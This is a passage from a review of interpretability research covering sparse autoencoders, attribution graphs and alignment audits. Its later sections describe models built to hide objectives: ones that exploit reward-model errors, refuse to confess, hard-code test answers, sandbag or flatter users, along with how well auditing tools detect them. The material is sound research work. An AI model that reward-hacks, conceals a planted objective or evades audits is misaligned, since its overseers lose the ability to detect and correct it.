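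The doubts about SCR described earlier do not apply directly to SHIFT, because SCR, as defined in *SAEBench* (2025), omits the human judgement that Marks and colleagues were testing. On the same gender task, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents an alternative that still relies on a person to identify the gender latents but needs fewer latents and much less computing time, particularly on large models.

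### Bad choices and bad dictionaries

SAEs detected concepts poorly in AxBench mostly because Neuronpedia's labels led to the wrong latents. Latents chosen by label had an average AUC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used training examples to choose latents from the same dictionaries, the average rose to 0.917, which suggests that the dictionaries usually had a latent that could detect the concept.

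Choosing better detectors did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing latents by their effect on the output improved steering, so poor choices of latents also explain part of the steering failure. How much they explain is unclear, because Arad and colleagues removed concepts with ineffective latents instead of looking for better latents for those concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen searched the dictionary and found effective latents for some common topics, but they kept only the best matches, so their results do not show how many other topics have no good latent.

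A better dictionary probably would not make SAE steering as effective as prompting. DiffMean, which uses no dictionary, also scored far below prompting. ReFT-r1 trains a direction for each concept specifically to steer the model, yet on Gemma 2 9B it scored 0.63 at one layer and 0.40 at the other, compared with 1.07 for prompting. Pushing an activation along one direction seems to be a cruder way to control a chat model than giving it an instruction, which chat models are trained to follow.

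The side effects in the unlearning results are harder to explain. Farrell and colleagues used latents that clearly concerned biology, so the labels were probably not the problem. The latents may have mixed dangerous knowledge with harmless knowledge, which would be a fault in the dictionary, or setting the latents to negative values may have been too crude an intervention.

A repeat of the gender experiment provides the clearest evidence of a fault in the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained specialised SAEs to capture rare concepts and used labels instead of human judgement to choose which latents to remove. The specialised SAEs had additional latents that influenced the classifier and accounted for some of what a general SAE had left in its reconstruction error. A person using only the general SAE could not have found those influences among its latents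 or removed them.

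## Tracing a model's computation with attribution graphs

Steering can show that a latent affects a model's answer, but not how the model got from the prompt to that answer. To trace the steps in between, researchers now draw attribution graphs, which show which latents influenced which others on a single prompt.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE on one layer decomposes an activation that the model has already computed. It can show that latents for Dallas and for capital cities are active, but not whether the Dallas latent helped to activate a Texas latent in a later layer. SAEs on several layers don't solve this, because the model's computation between those layers is nonlinear. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes each token separately. Dunefsky,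 Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, pointed out that an SAE latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

When an MLP lies between two latents, no fixed number describes how strongly the earlier one affects the later one, because the effect depends on which other latents are active. For example, suppose two latents have strengths p and q before the MLP, and one of its thousands of neurons computes ReLU(p + q − 1). Raising p from 0 to 1 increases that neuron's output by 1 if q is 1, but has no effect if q is 0.

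A transcoder avoids the problem by approximating the whole MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and is trained to predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the example, a single transcoder latent could fire only when p and q are both present. When it fires, its direct effect on a later latent is its value multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder column with the later latent's encoder row. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits, which are sets of connected units that together produce a behaviour. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also used transcoders for this purpose.

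At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into a method for larger models. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents each read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Write z₁ for the latents' values at layer 1 and D₁→ℓ for the decoder matrix that carries them to layer ℓ. The prediction ŷ_ℓ of that layer's MLP output adds up contributions from all layers so far:

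ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ z₁ + D₂→ℓ z₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ z_ℓ

The CLT has extra decoders because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced them with latents in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read but can also hide real steps. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other, and if the original model does this too, the CLT graph misrepresents how it works.

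### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The largest CLT had 10 million latents for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. They then built what they call a replacement model by replacing every MLP with the CLT's predictions and leaving the attention layers running as usual. Each mistake the replacement model makes changes the input to later layers, so errors build up.

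To study one prompt, they make a local replacement model that corrects these errors. They first run the original model and record three things:

- **Attention patterns:** how much each attention head reads from each earlier token. With these weights fixed, the head only copies a linear transformation of what it reads.
- **Normalisation:** the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep their size under control. Dividing by a fixed number is also linear.
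- **Errors:** the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction, at every layer and token.

They hold all of these constant and add the errors back, so the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match isn't evidence that the latents are right, because a badly trained CLT would also match once its larger errors were added back.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each latent's own threshold. The researchers can therefore calculate the direct influence of one latent on another as

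influence of s on t = (value of s) × (weight from s to t)

where the weight adds up every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. An error node has no inputs, because nothing in the replacement model explains where the error came from.

The influences on a latent add up to its value before the threshold. For example, if a Texas latent receives 3 from a Dallas latent, 1 from a latent for states, −0.5 from a third latent and 0.5 from an error node, its value before the threshold is 4. Ignoring signs, the influences total 5, so the Dallas latent accounts for 60 per cent of the total and the error node for 10 per cent.

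Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues convert every node's inputs to shares of this kind and put them in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If the Texas latent supplies half the input to "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Adding up paths of every length gives

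B = A + A² + A³ + …

The default pruning method keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, then prunes the connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. One graph for an acronym shrank to 55 nodes.

The researchers then label the remaining latents and group those that play the same role on the prompt. For example, three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts, but all three affected the model's acronym only because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group latents by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

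The last step is to test the graph on the original model. The researchers suppress or activate a group of latents and check whether later latents and the output change as predicted. Suppose that in the graph, group A activates group B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The informative results are the changes in C and in the word the model produces.

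### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The graph shows a path from Dallas latents to Texas latents, which promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say Austin". A separate path runs from latents for the word "capital" to a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The Kobe Bryant experiment by Templeton and colleagues had found latents for similar steps, but it covered only one layer, so it could not show how one step led to another.

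Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before testing them, and the results fit the graph. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which activated latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the answer changed to Sacramento when the prompt still said Dallas. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed stronger activation.

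The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas. A simplified diagram that shows only the two-step route would leave out the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced this word back to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

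Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" and change the words leading up to it. Intervening in the same way at other tokens had no effect. In 25 randomly chosen poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, possibly because the CLT lacks latents for some words or because the model doesn't always plan.

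Arithmetic allows a more exact check, because researchers can measure a latent's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to predict that the answer ends in 5. The other estimates the sum at around 92, and the two routes together produce 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the first route by suppressing the latents for the 6. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for the 9 should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The interventions support the separation into two routes, though the graph doesn't predict every answer.

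When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95 for 36 + 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contained none of these steps. The latent for 6 + 9 also fires outside arithmetic, for example when the model predicts the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's prediction to 1998.

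This case also shows how hard it is to label latents. Ameisen and colleagues had thought, based on ordinary text examples, that the 6 + 9 latent responded to any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the latent on every sum, whereas they couldn't test a latent about harmful requests on every possible request.

### How much the graphs explain

Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues published several measures of how far to trust the graphs:

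| Question | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the full replacement model choose the same next token as the original? | 50% | Largest CLT for the 18-layer model |
| How well does influence in the graph predict the effect of removing a latent on later latents? | Rank correlation of 0.72 | 20 prompts |
| How similar are the effects of a change in the local replacement model and in the original, one layer later? | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 | 18-layer model |
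| How often does a graph give satisfying insight? | About a quarter of prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers' estimate |

The 50 per cent figure comes from prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so it leaves out the easiest predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives this figure. The similarity in the third row gets much worse over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their accounts may be accurate only at a coarse level. They also usually tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a successful test weaker evidence.

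Two scores measure how much of the influence comes from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and latents rather than error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it includes only influence traced all the way from the prompt to the output. On one prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39 per cent of the influence on the output started at error nodes. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

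Path length can explain this gap. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from known sources, a two-step path can be traced back to the prompt 64 per cent of the time, and a four-step path 41 per cent. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A CLT therefore makes graphs more complete largely by shortening their paths.

On unusual text, errors can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

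Graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers found these latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not show them.

Feature splitting also makes graphs harder to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different latents, and a reader may not notice that it is the same.

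Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are success cases and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Explaining attention

Frozen attention patterns cause a different kind of gap, because the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular token. For example, when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, when the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the graph shows the model copying the letter but not how it identified B as the right answer.

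In principle, latents can explain attention too. A head decides how much token r should read from token s by calculating

score = (Qx_r) · (Kx_s)

where Q and K are matrices and x_r and x_s are the activations at the two tokens. If each activation is a sum of latent directions, the score is a sum with one term for every pair of latents, plus terms for the errors. With 100 active latents at each token, that makes 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens.

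In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added these explanations to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) instead splits the space in which attention scores are computed into a few interpretable parts, which represent properties such as a word's category.

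Others have replaced or changed the attention layers themselves. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines transcoders with sparse substitutes for attention heads. In a two-layer model, the method produced a clear graph of induction, the kind of copying in the "Aunt Sally" example, but the model was too weak for the method to reveal much else.

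*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparser. Across ten graphs, explaining 90 per cent of the influence carried by attention took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. This makes attention easier to trace, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

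### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The main challenge to this approach comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace circuits just as well without a transcoder, by using the model's own neurons. They compared neurons with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement test. For example, after reading "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to prefer "have" to "has".

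To test a circuit, they kept the chosen units as they were and set all the others of the same kind to their average values. They then measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units)

If the full model favours "have" by 4 points, the circuit alone favours it by 3.6, and m is 0 with every unit averaged, the faithfulness is 0.9. Their second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages out the circuit and keeps everything else. It is unrelated to Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and its completeness is 0 because the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

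Earlier studies also compared SAE latents with "neurons", but they used that word for the numbers in the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues used the values inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity. Each of these neurons can affect every number in the output, so a circuit made from output numbers may need a large share of them to capture the effect of a few neurons. Circuits made from the inner values were about 100 times smaller.

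SAE latents still had a small advantage, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed how they chose the units. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. Their alternative, RelP, makes the model linear around a single input, much as Ameisen and colleagues do. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of each neuron. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP assigns half the credit to each, because full credit for both would count the product twice.

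With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a very small part of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at every token. The researchers used the linear version of the model only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without matched pairs of singular and plural sentences.

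They then repeated the Dallas example with a chat version of the same model. Using RelP, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues, including Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the values of a group's neurons altered the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

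By changing the value of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

### Whether tracing needs a learned dictionary

The result undermines one reason for using SAEs, that circuits of neurons would be far too large. It is also a useful check on Lindsey and colleagues' account of the Dallas prompt, since a different model and different units gave a similar set of steps. But Arora and colleagues already had the six categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match is not fully independent.

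Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. They have since worked on automating the grouping and labelling of neurons.

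CLT graphs contain polysemantic units too. Ameisen and colleagues' graph about Michael Jordan includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. A unit with several meanings can still be useful in a graph of one prompt, because usually only one of its meanings is relevant there. Polysemantic neurons are therefore less of a problem for tracing than for labelling a whole model.

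Ameisen and colleagues had themselves compared both kinds of transcoder with neurons, and the transcoders did much better. They made the set of neurons sparse by setting all weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious test would be to keep every neuron and run the same tracing method. Keeping every neuron would leave no error from the MLPs, whereas setting weak activations to zero loses information. Even so, the comparison included automatic measures of interpretability, which favoured the transcoders.

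Arora and colleagues' main comparison used SAEs rather than CLTs, so it doesn't show whether neurons can give paths as short as a CLT's. Their benchmark also uses four simple sentence patterns, and a task that depends on rarer or more abstract concepts might need many more neurons.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". If that is right, it would help explain why sparsified MLPs and transcoders find similar circuits. The paper also discusses features that do not line up with single neurons, and the advantage of a transcoder would then depend on how many of these there are and how much they matter.

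Other researchers can now test these questions on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a free version of the tracing method, which people can also use on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues present replications and extensions on the same site, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training the transcoders and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the 0.61 in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but the models and prompts differ. For image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders replaced the MLPs about equally well. Both worked in the last layers but did worse when they replaced the MLPs throughout the model.

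Training a dictionary also takes more compute than using neurons, which need no training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B. They expected from the start that graphs made from raw neurons would yield "plenty of interesting insights".

The evidence therefore supports the tracing method more strongly than any particular choice of units. Researchers make the model linear around one prompt, follow the strongest influences and test them on the original model, and this works with either transcoder latents or neurons. A learned dictionary can make the graph shorter and its parts easier to name, but researchers can find the main steps without one for the problems that both groups have studied.

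## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Circuit tracing starts with a model's answer that someone wants to explain, whereas investigators in an alignment audit look for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what, if anything, they will find. Linear probes are of little use at that stage because the investigators don't yet know what to label. SAEs might do better because they need no labels.

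Researchers test whether a tool is useful by training a known behaviour into a model and asking investigators who haven't been told what it is to find it. They then compare how often investigators succeed with and without the tool.

### The hidden-objectives audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. Their target was a language model trained to exploit mistakes in reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about a set of these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded. If it had been taught that reward models rate recipes with chocolate more highly, for example, it might add chocolate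 where none belonged. An investigator who noticed only the chocolate would have found a symptom of the hidden objective, which was to get high ratings from reward models.

According to Anthropic, four teams investigated the model blind, and three found its objective. According to *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim AI, these three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data, and all three found the objective by finding the documents about reward models' mistakes.

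If some SAE latents are active when the model does something strange, an investigator can find such documents by looking up the training passages on which those latents fire most strongly. But someone with the training data can also find the documents by searching the text, so the result doesn't show that the teams needed SAEs. The failed team's result doesn't show this either, because that team lacked both the weights and the data.

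Human audits are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the same model with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. One weakness was that it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The agent had all three kinds of tool at once, so these figures don't isolate the SAE's contribution. Taylor and colleagues' 2025 UK study examined sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. Its auditors did not use SAEs, and the authors disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped.

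### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, enough to compare auditing tools one at a time. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, some models flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and the other half on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also gave each model either weaker or stronger training not to admit to the behaviour.

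The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and in 12 it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per target, or 896 in total.

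| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of these three without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely through the target's input and output. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's reply. These tools helped a great deal when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and gave the agent all the results, but none of them helped when the agent had to think of its own prompts.

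Five tools read or altered the target's activations: SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation into predicted tokens. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training, the average rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

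These averages include steering towards honesty, which did harm on every type of target, so they could obscure the benefit of a useful tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs brought little benefit on any type of target. They later found an error in the training data for some of the models, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. They had already reached much the same conclusion in a March 2026 post, which gives slightly different success rates.

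### What the SAE tool showed the agent

The SAE tool returned a fixed list of latents for each target model. To make the list, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the target on 50 general questions and passed its layer 50 activations through a public SAE. The company Goodfire had trained this SAE on the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour. The researchers kept the 50 most active latents at each token, along with Goodfire's labels for them.

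Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed from the list any latents that concerned syntax or other low-level properties of the text. It also scored how well the latents at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers dropped every token that scored below 0.4. They chose this cutoff by trying a range of values on 12 of the models.

The tool took no input, so the agent couldn't run the SAE on a suspicious reply or search for a latent by name. The list also didn't show which latents were more active in the target than in the original model. Choosing latents by their activation can miss important ones, as Templeton and colleagues' Kobe Bryant example showed.

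The clearest success was with a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE list. The list included latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

If the list made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would turn up in only about 1 in 130 such comparisons. But Sheshadri and colleagues selected this example from many models, and it was one of the 12 they had used to tune the filter. The agent did better on it with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion.

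### The tool-to-agent gap

A list of latents can contain a good clue that an auditing agent fails to use. One AuditBench model "solves" impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The list of SAE latents for this model included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. Agents that saw the list asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the model was hard-coding test answers.

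Tools that produced good evidence when tested separately often failed to improve the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They measured the quality of each tool's evidence in two ways. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read only the tool's output and made ten guesses. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the right answer and judged whether each piece of output pointed towards it. The second test is easier for a tool to do well on, because a clue is easier to recognise once you know the answer.

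Part of the reason is that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Some tools also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many of their questions pursued ideas from the summaries. SAE lists are a particular problem because an agent has to decide which of many latents matter without knowing what it is looking for.

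A stronger investigator would probably get more out of the same list, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a weak investigator can't fully explain the gap, because on the AI regulation model the same agent succeeded almost every time with three other tools and only half the time with SAEs. A stronger agent would presumably also do better with ordinary chat, so a higher success rate with SAEs would not by itself mean that the SAEs were contributing more.

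The dictionary may be a larger handicap. Because Goodfire trained it on the original Llama model, it can reveal a planted behaviour only through concepts that model already had. Those concepts are enough for AI regulation, a common topic with its own latents, but are less likely to be enough for a habit of praising only Anthropic researchers, which combines ordinary concepts in an unusual way. None of the activation-based tools helped the agent find that habit. However, the 50 general questions may never have triggered it, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have revealed it.

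Sheshadri and colleagues did not train or fine-tune an SAE on each target, so AuditBench can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so might help, since Smith and colleagues' SAE probes improved when they fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data.

Commenters on a forum copy of *AuditBench* disagreed about how much to conclude from the result. One found it surprising because the models had learned not to confess in conversation, which should have handicapped prompting more than tools that read activations. They called it "a meaningful negative update" on the use of interpretability for auditing. Another agreed but thought it counted mainly against the best current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of the range of possible tools. The second view seems right for SAEs in particular, because AuditBench tested only one dictionary, at one layer, through one fixed list.

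### Reference feature atlases

Even an SAE trained on the target leaves an auditor with thousands of latents, nearly all of which represent concepts that any language model would represent. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove these common concepts first. They train one dictionary, which they call an atlas, on four open models together. Its encoder takes all four models' activations on a token and produces a single set of latent values z. Each model has its own decoder, which turns z back into that model's activation.

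To audit a fifth model, they run it on the same text as the other four and leave the atlas unchanged. They then fit a matrix D that predicts the new model's activation h from z as well as possible, and subtract the prediction:

r = h − Dz

Dz should capture most of what the new model shares with the other four. The method then trains a small SAE on the remainder r, so that its latents describe what is specific to the new model. The crosscoder, an older tool for comparing models, puts shared and model-specific latents in the same dictionary, and researchers separate them afterwards by comparing the size of each model's decoder directions.

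Wu and Che tested the method by planting three objectives in Mistral 7B and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models learned to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to defend Ptolemy's epicycles (an ancient theory of planetary motion), or to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They generated one set of answers that displayed the objective and a control set that did not, then ranked the latents by how much more active each was on the first set. Finally, they looked for the highest-ranked latent that clearly concerned the objective.

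| Method | Average rank of that latent | Data needed for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the target | 12 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder trained on the target and Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 400 million tokens |
| SAE trained on the remainder r | 1 | 52,622 tokens to fit D, and 360 transcripts |

The first two rows cover Mistral only, because Wu and Che did not retrain those methods for Qwen. The atlas ranked the right latent first on both models in every repetition. The data column excludes the 150 million tokens used to build the atlas, but one atlas can serve many audits.

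The difference in rank is smaller than it looks, because each of these SAEs has 4,096 latents. A latent ranked 12th is in the top 0.3 per cent, and an auditor who read the first 20 labels would usually find it. The atlas's latents also separated the two sets of answers no more sharply than the other methods' latents did. Its top six were typically 8.5 times as active on answers that showed the objective as on controls, compared with 9.7 times for the ordinary SAE and 10.7 for the crosscoder.

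The training data also differed. The SAE on the remainder learned from the transcripts that Wu and Che used for the ranking, while the other two methods trained on 400 million tokens, which must have included much unrelated text. In the dessert experiment on Mistral, 9,991 of the remainder SAE's 17,056 training tokens came from answers to the prompts that brought out the objective. A dictionary trained on so much text about mousse is likely to learn a separate latent for mousse, even without an atlas. A fairer control would train an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts without subtracting Dz.

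A more basic limitation is that the ranking starts from answers that already show the objective. In these experiments, the model expressed the objective on every prompt in the first set, so anyone reading a few answers would see it repeatedly recommend Lunaria Mousse. The experiments show that the method can locate a known behaviour inside the model, but they don't test whether an auditor could discover an unknown one, as AuditBench does.

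Wu and Che also checked that the latents affected the output. They subtracted the combined directions of the top six from the activations while the model wrote. As they increased the strength of the subtraction from 14 to 15 to 16, the share of answers expressing the planted objective fell from 59 to 5 to 0 per cent. The control answers never expressed the objective, even before the intervention, so they provide little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che note that such interventions can make answers generic.

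### From planted to natural behaviour

Because researchers know which behaviours were planted in the AuditBench models, they can tell when an auditing agent misses one. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or the audit may have missed it. Planting behaviours also lets researchers run the same test hundreds of times with different tools.

But this success rate doesn't account for false alarms. The AuditBench agent is told that there is a behaviour to find and is not penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A commenter on *AuditBench* mentions this leniency as one reason why chat alone did so well. In a real audit, someone would have to follow up every guess, and the agent would make ten guesses even for a harmless model. The scoring can also be too strict, because an agent that finds a real fault in the original Llama model gets no credit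 for it.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit, citing a finding by Minder and colleagues that training on a narrow topic leaves readable traces in a model's activations. But SAEs might be better at exposing natural behaviours, because a behaviour that arose in ordinary training would already be in the model when researchers trained the SAE, so the SAE would at least have had a chance to learn it. Tests with planted behaviours could therefore overstate or understate how useful SAEs would be for finding natural ones.

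The agent's success depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. Its average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training not to confess, and 22.2 per cent on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that how well interpretability methods work on a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. Nobody knows which method best imitates a problem that arises by itself, so success on only one type of target is weak evidence that a tool would work on such problems.

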